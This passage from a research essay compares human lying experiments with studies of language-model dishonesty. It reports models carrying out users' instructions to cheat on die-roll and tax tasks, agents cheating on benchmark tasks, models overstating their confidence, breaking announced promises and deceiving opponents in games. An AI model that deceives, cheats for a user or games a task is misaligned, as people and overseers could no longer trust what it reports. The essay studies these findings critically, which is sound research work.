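and $\ell = 0.16$. About 16 percent of the people who did not roll a six claimed one, which is 13 percent of the whole group. Researchers still use this logic. Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo (2026), in *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, a trial they registered in April, treat any share of fives above one in six as lying.

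The estimate misses smaller lies, such as rolling a one and reporting a four. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment, participants reported a die roll and received that many Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. Thirty-five percent reported a five, but 27 percent reported a four, also well above one in six. Only 6.4 percent reported a six. Nobody had a reason to invent a six, so those reports were probably true. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so they made up about 6 × 6.4, or 38 percent, of the group. About 20 percent lied as much as they could. Many of the rest seem to have told smaller lies, although a bigger lie would have paid more and nobody could have proved it.

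### Lies with a victim

In the deception game, also called the sender-receiver game, a lie costs another participant money. In Uri Gneezy's 2005 version, one option paid the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while the other paid the sender $6 and the receiver $5. Only the sender knew the amounts. The receiver chose an option after reading the sender's message about which one would pay the receiver more. Thirty-six percent of senders lied. When the lie gained the sender $1 but cost the receiver $10, 17 percent lied. When the gain and the cost were both $10, 52 percent lied.

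The researcher knows the payoffs in this game and so can identify each false message. But a sender who expects not to be believed may tell the truth in order to deceive the receiver, as *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (2017) notes.

### How much do people cheat?

*The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 44,050 choices from 565 experiments. The experiments used die rolls, coin flips, deception games and the matrix task, in which people search grids for numbers that add up to ten and report how many grids they solved. A similar share of people lied about dice and about matrices, but those who lied about dice exaggerated considerably more. Dishonesty also varied with the size of the reward, the harm to others, and participants' age and gender, and it was higher in laboratories than in the field. So there is no single human cheating rate to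 compare a model with. Still, participants in the 90 experiments that Johannes Abeler and colleagues pooled in 2019 gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a popular explanation in 2008. In their view, people want the money but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they lie only as much as they can without damaging that self-image. Someone who lies by reporting a four rather than a five can still feel fairly honest.

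*Honest Lies* supports a less flattering account, in which people report a four because a five looks suspicious. In its experiment, 95 percent of participants were willing to pay to appear honest, but only 44 percent showed a preference for honesty itself. Once they had established an honest appearance, people cheated as much as possible.

### Which human findings have held up?

The self-image paper's best-known experiment did not replicate. Mazar and colleagues had reported that people who first recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer matrices than people who recalled ten books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a joint replication in 2018, and its main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories, found that people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more. The experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that a moral reminder reduces cheating. Partial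 lying is a separate observation, which the failed replication does not affect.

In another famous result, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported in 2012 that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, reported that they could not replicate it. A year later the blog Data Colada presented evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's car insurance experiment, and the journal retracted the paper.

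The problem goes beyond two papers. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 test results from 99 of the articles in Gerlach and colleagues' collection. He estimated that if researchers exactly repeated the studies that had found significant results, only about 38 percent (range 26 to 49 percent) would again find a significant result in the same direction. The finding that groups over-report high rolls is much better supported than claims about what makes people more or less honest. A model that fails to respond to a supposed influence on honesty may therefore be behaving as people do.

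### Delegating the lie

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what happens when people hand such tasks to a machine. In the first two main studies, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The table shows how many people stayed honest when they reported the rolls themselves and when they used each of three kinds of machine.

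| How the person reported | What the person did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported the ten rolls | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The machines were simple programs, so these results are about people, not language models. Köbis and colleagues argue that a person who writes rules must spell out the lie, whereas a person who turns a dial can ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine. The 95 percent is high for a die-roll task, partly because the researchers could see the rolls, which tends to make people more honest.

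Part of the drop in honesty on the dial comes from the scoring. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would look honest about 14 percent of the time, close to the observed figure. But the choices weren't random, since at least a third of those who cheated chose the most extreme setting, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

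### Do models carry out dishonest instructions?

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, one set for a person and one for a chatbot. Some only hinted at cheating, such as a participant quoted in Scientific American who wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By their own account, people asked for at least some cheating in about 25 percent of the instructions, and they did not ask for significantly more from the chatbot than from the person.

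Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus for reporting what the writer of the instructions had wanted. GPT-4 received the same instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports in a summary with the same title that people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions in over 96 percent of cases. When told to cheat fully, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time.

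A further test used only the instructions written for chatbots. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent. All four are conversational models, so the results don't show how reasoning affects lying.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. People carried out 26 percent of requests to cheat fully by declaring nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61 percent.

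In these tax cases, GPT-4 declared the full income 35 percent of the time, as often as people did. But it declared part of the income only 4 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for people. Human agents may have compromised to ease their conscience. Their bonus also depended on matching what the writer wanted, so they may have declared part of the income because they were unsure what that was.

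Köbis and colleagues argue that people have moral reservations about cheating for someone else, which a small bonus may not outweigh, and that models have no such reservations. A simpler account is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and these models did so. Both accounts could be true, and neither implies that a model would choose to cheat on its own, since the models nearly always reported honestly when instructed to be honest.

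### Which warnings reduced cheating?

The researchers tried three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They tested each one in the system prompt and at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the messages in either position. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated unless the ban was at the end of the user's message. This limits the ban's use as a safeguard, because a user who wants to cheat has no reason to include it.

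Warnings at the end of the user's message worked better in the tax game, where all three kept every model except Llama mostly honest. Köbis and colleagues suggest that newer models resisted the warnings because their training put more weight on pleasing the user. This is a guess, since the study had only one older model for comparison.

The general message, which resembles the Ten Commandments reminder, made GPT-4 mostly honest, although moral reminders had practically no effect on people in the joint replication. This is probably because a model treats a reminder in its prompt as another instruction. A finding that failed to replicate in people can therefore appear to hold in a model for reasons unrelated to the original theory.

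*CheatBench* (2026) tested more recent models with different temptations, comparing nine AI agents on tasks that they could complete by cheating. Explicit reminders often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating score rose after a reminder to do its own work. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers asked agents to show their chess ability against other players instead of asking them to beat the best chess programs. Asking for something nearly impossible may therefore produce cheating that a more ordinary request would not.

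### Can a model roll a die in private?

Köbis and colleagues told the models what the rolls were. A closer copy of the human task would ask a model to roll an imaginary die and report the result, but the estimate of lying would then be invalid, because it assumes that honest reports follow the odds of a fair die, and the numbers models make up don't.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model to flip a coin 200 times, in separate calls, and it answered "heads" 85 percent of the time. If heads had paid money, the usual calculation would be

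$$0.85=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\ell$$

so 70 percent of the "people" who flipped tails would have lied. Nobody had offered the model anything.

The error can also go the other way. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities that open-weight models gave to each number when asked for a random one. After post-training, the models almost never gave the lowest or highest number in the range, whether the range ended at 5, 10 or 100. Ansari did not test a range of 1 to 6, but a model with the same bias would almost never report a six, so it would look honest in a task where a six paid the most. Before post-training, the models already chose the ends of the range only 30 to 60 percent as often as the average number in between, so post-training strengthened an existing bias. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also warns against treating models' outputs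 as valid random draws.

A researcher could compare the model's paid answers with its answers when no money is at stake, instead of with a fair die. That would show whether payment changes the answers, but a changed answer is a lie only if there was a roll to lie about. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that agrees to think of a number actually has one. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number.

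If a model settles on a number before the question and answers truthfully, its shares of "yes" answers to the ten questions should add up to 1, even if the number varies between conversations. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered "no" to nearly every question. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.09. But its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty, so the close match was probably a coincidence.

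Suppose an experimenter asks one of these models to think of a number, and the model says it has one in mind. The experimenter then promises a donation to charity if the number was even, and the model answers "eight". Its claim to have a number in mind may have been false, but "eight" didn't misreport an earlier number, because there wasn't one.

The experimenter can give the model a real roll to report, either in the prompt or through a random-number tool. The experimenter's records then reveal individual lies, which the human task can't do, but they also remove the privacy that the human task was designed to provide. The prompt can claim that nobody will check, but that tests how the model responds to the claim. Comparing a prompt that says the roll is visible with one that says it is hidden would at least show whether a model's honesty depends on apparent observation, as the appearance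 account predicts for people.

Experimenters can often read a model's written plans as well. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Lie*, had models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of several games. In most cases where a model broke its announcement, it had already written in its private plan that it would. By contrast, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that models broke public promises in about 57 percent of scenarios, mostly without acknowledging it in their text. That study's prompt stated what the models had announced and instructed them to maximise their outcome, so they may have treated the promise as a fact about the scenario rather than their own commitment.

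### Do models tell partial lies?

Some studies tell a model its true score or state and let it decide what to report. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), the prompt told a model its exact chance of being right on each task, and the model overstated that chance in every kind of situation tested. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this, because the model already had the correct figure.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, ran a sender-receiver game in which the exaggerations looked much more like partial lies. The model saw a true value $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number $a$. The receiver did best when $a$ equalled $\omega$, but the model's payoff was

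$$U=-(a-\omega-b)^2$$

so it did best when $a$ was higher than the truth by a fixed amount $b$. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and left Llama 3.3 out of the pooled results because it often broke the required format. The others typically reported the truth plus $b$. If the true value was 0.50 and $b$ was 0.12, the message was about 0.62.

This small exaggeration doesn't show restraint, because a sender with no scruples would also say 0.62. If the receiver believes the message, 0.62 gives the model its highest possible payoff of zero, while the truth gives −0.0144 and a claim of 1.00 gives −0.1444. In the die-roll task, the biggest lie always pays the most, so a smaller lie suggests restraint.

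The strategy also fails against a receiver who understands it, because that receiver subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.50, which leaves the model no better off than if it had told the truth. In the most informative equilibrium of this game, the sender would reveal only whether the value was above or below 0.26. The models reveal more than the theory predicts, as people also tend to do. Telling the models to be honest instead of to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

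So far, models have shown little sign of the partial cheating seen in people. The clearest comparison is the tax game, where GPT-4 rarely compromised between honesty and full cheating, but it was carrying out someone else's request. A better test would give a model a real die roll and a reward that rises with the number it reports, without telling it what to maximise, and count how often it reports a number between the actual roll and the highest possible one.

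### Does cheating in one task predict cheating in another?

The die-roll task is useful partly because it predicts what people do elsewhere. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites studies in which people who lied about dice were also more likely to ride public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason. Models have not shown the same consistency. In *CheatBench*, some agents that rarely cheated in one category cheated often in another. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could keep nearly all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. A model's score in a die-roll task may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will exaggerate the results of its coding work.

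In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) tried to create a more general tendency toward dishonesty. They had Qwen 2.5 32B guess bloggers' gender from their writing, then trained copies of it on either its correct or its wrong answers. Both kinds of training changed the model's honesty by nearly the same amount on an unrelated test about topics that China censors. The effect on other tasks was weak even when they selected persuasive wrong answers and found signs that the model had often encoded the right answer internally.

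This result may not hold for other kinds of training, because other researchers have found that narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly. Africa and Pfau suspect that a model would become generally dishonest only if it had to keep information private over time and was rewarded for concealing it. The die-roll task involves neither, since it uses a single roll that the experimenter can also see.

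## Does reasoning make models more honest or less?

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that models recommended honesty more often after step-by-step reasoning than when they answered directly. They write that people, by contrast, "tend to become less honest given time to deliberate". The result for models might seem surprising, because a lie is often the option that earns the most, and reasoning made many models less cooperative in single games.

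If both claims are true, reasoning has opposite effects on honesty in models and people, and the human finding reverses in models. The evidence on models comes from new experiments on several model families. For the evidence on people, Yuan and colleagues cite two papers, both about the same game.

### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

Yuan and colleagues wrote a set of social dilemmas called DoubleBind. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or credit the teammate and lose a raise. The researchers set the raise at six amounts from $1,000 to $100,000 and kept the rest of the text the same to see how the cost of honesty affected the answer. They also added monetary costs to dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. In one of these, a competitor in an online game finds a bug that guarantees victory in a match with prize money.

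Each dilemma came with two options, A and B, in random order. The researchers had classed one as honest and the other as deceptive, but they didn't tell the model this and only asked it to choose.

They measured the choice in two ways. For a direct answer, they stopped the model right after the dilemma and read the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next token. For a reasoned answer, they had the model discuss the dilemma first, then asked for a decision and read the same two probabilities. They set the length of the discussion at 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or left it open.

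The main tests used six open-weight conversational models: three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen3 and one of Olmo 3. Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 trained to reason, and ran Gemini 3 Flash at low, medium and high levels of reasoning.

### More honest after reasoning

When the models answered without reasoning first, the honest option had the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. Its probability tended to fall when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made the honest option more probable in all three model families, and longer reasoning generally raised its probability further.

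Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, also became more honest with reasoning, but the level of reasoning made a negligible difference. In the smaller models, honesty generally increased with longer reasoning. Extra reasoning may add little once a model has reached its final answer, which the smaller models usually did long before they stopped writing.

Some of them switched to honesty even earlier. In many cases, the instruction to deliberate was enough to change the answer before the model had written a word. Part of what looks like an effect of reasoning is therefore an effect of the prompt, perhaps because asking a model to deliberate carefully suggests that the question is a moral one.

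The models also tended to choose whichever option came last, and reasoning weakened this bias. Reasoning raised honesty more when the deceptive option was last, as expected if it were correcting the bias. But honesty also rose in nearly every test in which the honest option was last, so correcting the bias can't explain the whole effect.

### Can a reader predict the answer from the reasoning?

Reasoning might make models more honest by building a case for honesty. If so, a reader should be able to predict the model's recommendation from its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 3 Flash texts in which Gemma 3 27B reasoned about a dilemma. They cut off each text just before it revealed the decision, which left 996 words on average. Half of the texts led to an honest recommendation and half to a deceptive one. Gemini correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations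 but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones.

Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance and call the reasoning an unreliable guide to the answer. But that figure needs to be read with the first, because someone guessing at random would also have got only half of the honest endings right. Given 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, Gemini would have predicted deception 56 times and been right 53 times (95 percent). It would have predicted honesty 144 times and been right 97 times (67 percent). So when Gemma's reasoning seemed to lead to deception, it nearly always did, but almost half of the deceptive answers followed reasoning that seemed to lead to honesty.

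One of Gemma's dilemmas shows how this can happen. A babysitter has given a hungry child a chicken sandwich, although the parents are strict vegetarians. The parents find the wrapper and ask who ate the sandwich. The babysitter can tell the truth or claim to have eaten it. Gemma's reasoning lists advantages and drawbacks of both options at length, including many objections to lying, but then recommends the lie, mainly to protect the child from punishment.

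Raters also identified honest endings more often than deceptive ones for other models, but the gap was smaller. These models' reasoning had no fixed outline, so Yuan and colleagues could not cut it cleanly before the decision and kept the first 1,000 words instead. The raters then identified 99 percent of honest endings and 81 percent of deceptive ones for Qwen3 30B, and 93 and 73 percent for Olmo 3. Many of these texts probably revealed the decision, which would make both kinds of ending easier to identify.

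### Are deceptive answers less stable?

The content of the reasoning did not fully explain the answers, so Yuan and colleagues propose that deception is *metastable*, meaning it lasts only until something disturbs it, like a ball resting in a shallow dip above a deep valley, which represents honesty. Each token of reasoning gives the ball a small push. The ball is more likely to leave the dip than the valley, so the model tends to end up honest whatever the reasoning is about.

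They disturbed the models in three ways:

- *Paraphrase.* They reworded the dilemma, changed its punctuation or swapped the order of the options.
- *Resampling.* They had the model reason about the same dilemma five times at temperature 1, and compared the first answer with the other four.
- *Noise.* They added small random numbers to the model's internal calculations as it wrote.

All three changed deceptive answers to honest ones at a higher rate than the reverse. Noise did this only when the models reasoned before answering. When they answered directly, it mostly had no effect, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to adding the noise only once instead of at every token.

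But resampling would give this result even if deceptive answers were no less stable. Suppose a model is always honest in 60 out of 100 dilemmas and answers the other 40 as if by tossing a coin. Its first answers will be honest in about 80 dilemmas and deceptive in about 20. All 20 deceptive answers come from the coin-toss dilemmas, so about 10 of them, or 50 percent, change on a second try. Only 20 of the 80 honest answers come from coin-toss dilemmas, so about 10 of the 80, or 12.5 percent, change. Deceptive answers flip four times as often, even though the two options are equally stable in every dilemma where the model wavers.

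When honest answers are more common than deceptive ones, redrawing answers at random will switch a larger share of the deceptive ones, because the same number switch in each direction but the deceptive group is smaller. This probably explains some of the difference under paraphrase and noise.

Another of their tests partly avoids this problem. They stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded which answer it preferred at that point. They used only dilemmas in which the direct and reasoned answers differed, with equal numbers ending in honesty and in deception. Runs of honest preferences were longer than runs of deceptive ones, and reasoning that ended in deception changed direction more often. This is better evidence that the models return to honesty easily. Still, even without a valley, a model that merely leaned towards honesty at each sentence would also produce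 longer honest runs.

Reasoning also changed the answers to different dilemmas in different models. For each pair of models, Yuan and colleagues took the dilemmas where reasoning had switched at least one model's answer from deceptive to honest. On average, it had switched both models' answers in only 17 percent of these dilemmas. They conclude that the effect depends more on the quirks of each model than on the dilemma. But reasoning can switch an answer to honest only if the direct answer was deceptive, so two models that gave deceptive direct answers to different dilemmas would overlap little regardless of how reasoning worked.

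### The shape of the deceptive region

The stability account also predicts a difference inside the model. Just before a model states its choice, its last layer holds thousands of numbers that determine the next token. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space. Yuan and colleagues predicted that the points leading to deceptive answers would fill a narrower or more fragmented region than the points leading to honest ones.

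To test this, they took pairs of points from two pieces of reasoning that ended in the same kind of recommendation and the same letter. They moved from one point to the other in small steps and counted the path as surviving if the model gave that letter a probability above 50 percent at every step. A path that failed suggested a hole in the region. They then repeated the test with random noise. The table gives the percentage of paths that survived.

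| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs, with noise | Deceptive pairs, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 83.9 | 99.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100 | 49.7 | 87.4 | 38.4 |

Two of the four models fit the prediction well. In the other two, every deceptive path survived without noise, and with this amount of noise the difference between honest and deceptive paths was small. When the researchers doubled the noise, the difference was clearer in Gemma 3 4B, where 82 percent of honest paths survived and 73 percent of deceptive ones did.

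The meaning of a hole is also unclear. If the points come from the very end of the network, the remaining calculation is close to a weighted sum, so when both ends of a path rank "B" above "A", every blend of the two must too. A failed path without noise would then mean that "B" had lost probability, perhaps to unrelated tokens, and not that the model had switched to the honest option.

Even a clear difference in shape would not show that reasoning works by pushing the model around this space. Having the model write about something irrelevant would test this directly. If the effect comes from the pushes rather than the content, 16 sentences about gardening should make the model nearly as honest as 16 sentences about the dilemma. The experiments so far show that reasoning moves these models' recommendations towards honesty, and the geometric account is one possible explanation.

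### Are people more honest when they have less time?

In the first of the two human papers, *Does the truth come naturally?*, Capraro (2016) had 1,013 Americans play a deception game online. Each participant learned that they would be in Group 1 or Group 2 and would have to report which one. A true report paid the participant and a stranger 10 cents each, while a false one paid the participant 20 cents and the stranger 9.

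Participants knew in advance that lying would pay more, but the computer revealed the group number only on the decision screen, so they couldn't work out which number to type until the clock had started. Half had five seconds to answer, and half had to wait at least 30. Under time pressure, 56.7 percent told the truth, compared with 44.2 percent after a delay.

Capraro explains this with the social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand and colleagues proposed to explain cooperation. On this account, honesty, like cooperation, is a habit people form in daily life, where lying damages their reputation.

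Participants in a hurry may have told the truth only because the screen showed their own group number, which they could simply copy. Capraro, Schulz and Rand (2018), in *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game*, tested this with 1,389 people by showing half of them the *other* player's number, so that copying it would be a lie. They also changed the payments for a lie to 15 cents for the liar and 5 cents for the other player, because in the first study a lie had increased the total payout.

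Among people who saw their own number, 65.5 percent were honest under pressure and 56.8 percent after a delay. Among those who saw the other player's number, 72.5 percent were honest under pressure and 69.7 percent after a delay, but this difference could easily be chance. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since it would have made the second group less honest under pressure.

It could still be part of the explanation. Suppose that time pressure raises honesty by $h$ percentage points and makes another $c$ percent of people copy the number they see, which helps honesty in one group and hurts it in the other. Then

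$$h+c=8.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h-c=2.8$$

so $h$ is about 6 and $c$ about 3. On this reading the effect on honesty is roughly half of the 12.5 points in the first study. The data are too noisy to show that $c$ differs from zero, and Capraro and colleagues offer other explanations. People who see the other player's number need an extra step to work out their own, and the reminder of the other player may make them more honest at any speed.

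Few participants in either study decided within the time limit. The average response under time pressure took more than ten seconds in both studies, and only 8.4 percent of people in the second met the five-second deadline. Both studies analysed everyone, including those who missed the deadline, which avoids the selection problem in the early work on cooperation. But they compare ten seconds of thought with 30 or 40 seconds, rather than intuition with deliberation.

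People under time pressure may also tell the truth because they haven't noticed that they could gain by lying. Capraro's review describes a 2018 experiment by Tim Lohse and colleagues in which this explained why time pressure raised honesty. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the prompt listed the deceptive option, so the models could not overlook it.

### Does it matter who the lie hurts?

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 2012 Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported that people cheated more in a die-roll task when they had only 20 seconds. Two later replications with analyses planned in advance did not find this effect. A supporter of intuitive honesty could also object that participants know the best-paying number before they roll, so they can decide to lie before the clock starts.

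*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants in total. Each experiment compared a normal condition with one that encouraged intuition, through time pressure, a memory load, tiredness or some other method. The meta-analysis excluded hypothetical scenarios, so participants in every experiment could gain something by actually cheating.

Whether encouraging intuition made people lie more depended on the victim. In the 57 experiments where the victim was abstract, such as the research budget, it raised the odds of lying by 46 percent. If 30 percent of people would normally lie, about 38 percent would do so when encouraged to rely on intuition. In the other 16 experiments, where the victim was a specific person, usually another participant, encouraging intuition had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that in those experiments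 an impulse to take the money and an impulse not to hurt anyone cancel out.

Results varied widely within each group. For abstract victims, the estimated odds of lying in individual settings ranged from less than half to about five times the normal odds. When Köbis restricted the analysis to the seven most precise experiments, intuition made people clearly *more* honest towards a specific victim. But all four experiments behind that finding used Capraro's deception game, and they include the studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, so the finding doesn't independently confirm those studies.

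*Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also questions the evidence for abstract victims. In 30 of the 73 experiments, researchers tried to exhaust people's self-control, often with a demanding task, before tempting them to be dishonest. Replications of such methods have often found effects close to zero.

Cheng and colleagues preregistered their main analysis and ran their own test with 764 people in China. Participants rolled three virtual dice and reported the first, earning one yuan per point. Half had 13 seconds for the whole task and half had no time limit. In the version with a specific victim, a participant shared seven yuan with another player, so a higher report left that player with less. In the other version, nobody shared the money. The table compares their results with those of the two deception-game studies.

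| Experiment | Honest under time pressure | Honest with more time | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capraro, first deception game | 56.7% | 44.2% | +12.5 |
| Capraro and colleagues, own number shown | 65.5% | 56.8% | +8.7 |
| Capraro and colleagues, other player's number shown | 72.5% | 69.7% | +2.8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, specific victim | 69.1% | 70.7% | −1.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, abstract victim | 77.0% | 79.6% | −2.6 |

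Time pressure had no detectable effect on cheating in the dice experiment, whether or not there was a specific victim. People cheated more when another player stood to lose, the opposite of what was expected. The researchers suggest that sharing a pot may have made the task feel like a competition.

This doesn't rule out a modest effect of time. People under time pressure finished in 10.4 seconds on average and the others in 14.1, a difference of only 3.7 seconds. Participants may also have suspected, correctly, that the program recorded their rolls.

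The evidence about people is therefore much weaker than the evidence about models. Having less time to decide seems to make people somewhat more honest in one deception game, but the evidence across all kinds of lying doesn't support a general rule that people become less honest when they deliberate. A 2024 meta-analysis by Capraro finds that people intuitively tend to avoid being harmed and to avoid harming others, which would favour honesty in some situations and lying in others.

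### Advising and acting

Even if the human effect were reliable, the two sets of experiments measure different things. The models recommend what somebody else should do and neither gain nor lose by the answer, whereas the people choose their own actions and earn real money by lying. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured recommendations and that a model might act differently under stress.

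Thinking might also lead people to recommend honesty more often, even if it led them to lie more themselves. Someone with time to consider a friend's dilemma may think of the risk of getting caught or the damage to a working relationship. These risks matter in the story about the teammate's analysis but hardly matter in an anonymous game with a stranger. Reasoning could therefore lead both models and people to favour honesty in the dilemmas and lying in the game.

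The lies differ too. In Capraro's game, the liar benefits by taking a few cents from a stranger. In the dilemmas, the "deceptive" option is sometimes the kinder one. The babysitter's lie protects the child, while the "honest" answer blames the child and leaves out who supplied the sandwich. In another dilemma, a pregnant woman's conservative community may shun her, and concealing the pregnancy counts as deception, though many people would not consider it dishonest.

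Post-training may also have taught the models what good advice looks like, which would affect even their direct answers. Yuan and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and they ask whether post-training is why deceptive answers are fragile. Running the same dilemmas on versions without post-training would help answer this.

### Do better reasoners deceive more?

A game in which the model is a player comes closer to the human experiments. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, had eight models play simple games with two options. The model privately chose an option and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The standard instructions didn't mention lying. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named a different option from the one the model had chosen.

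They varied whether a lie could help. In the competitive game, one player won if the choices matched and the other won if they differed, so misleading the opponent was useful. In the cooperative game, both players did best by choosing the same high-paying option. In a third game, every outcome paid zero. In a final version of the competitive game, the other player chose before the message arrived, so the message could not affect that choice.

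The table gives the number of deceptive messages in 144 runs of each game. It also gives the models' scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems that Taylor and Bergen used to measure reasoning ability.

| Model | MATH score | Competitive | Cooperative | All payoffs zero | Message too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 61.0% | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.9% | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
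| Llama 3 70B | 50.4% | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.5% | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.1% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.4% | 7 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not used | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 |

Five models deceived significantly more in the competitive game than when the payoffs were zero or the message came too late, so their false messages were not just random mismatches between what they wrote and what they chose. The cooperative game also suggests this, since in 164 of its 172 deceptive runs the model announced the option that was best for both players after secretly choosing the safe one.

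The link to reasoning is much less certain, and Taylor and Bergen call their evidence for it weak. They correlated seven models' MATH scores with how much more each model deceived in the competitive game than in each of the other three conditions. Only the comparison with the cooperative game gave a significant correlation, 0.81, and without Claude Opus it falls to about 0.62, which is not significant with six models. The correlation between MATH scores and deception in the competitive game alone is about 0.54, which is also not significant.

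"Reasoning" also means different things in the two studies. Yuan and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Taylor and Bergen compared models that are better and worse at mathematics, which also differ in size, developer and post-training. The two results don't conflict, because a more capable model might be better at recognising when a lie would help it and still lie less after writing out its reasoning.

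Taylor and Bergen cite more direct evidence on written reasoning. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff reported that asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more deceptive in short stories that invited them to mislead someone. If that holds for current models, the effect of reasoning on honesty depends on the task, as its effect on cooperation seems to.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would give models and people the same task and the same role. Capraro, Schulz and Rand's deception game is a reasonable choice because it is short and already has human results. However, it is old enough that models may have read about it. Changing the game's labels and payments would reduce that risk.

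Some participants would play the game, and others would advise a player. In each role, people would answer either quickly or after a delay, and models would answer either directly or after reasoning. To make the conditions more comparable, people in the delay group could write out their thoughts, as models do when they reason. Half of each group would see the other player's number, so that copying what is on the screen would not be mistaken for honesty.

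Payment is harder to match between humans and models. One solution is to have every participant play on behalf of a real person, who would receive the winnings at the expense of a real stranger. Participants would then gain nothing themselves, but a lie would still benefit one person and harm another. A separate group of people playing for their own money would show how much self-interest changes the result. The instructions should not tell anyone to maximise earnings, since a model might lie just to comply.

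In a third condition, models would write irrelevant text of the same length before answering, and people would do an unrelated task during the delay. This would separate the effect of thinking about the decision from the effects of writing or waiting, and would also test the geometric account.

The human part would need around 1,000 people in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in honesty from 60 to 66 percent, which is about the size of the effect that remains after allowing for copying. Capraro and colleagues had about 350. The model part would need many different models whose reasoning researchers can switch on and off.

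We need to know whether deliberation changes honesty differently in models and people who have the same role. If it makes advisers more honest and players less honest, whether they are human or model, then the contrast that Yuan and colleagues draw is between giving advice and acting for oneself, rather than between models and people.

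## How closely do models match people across many experiments?

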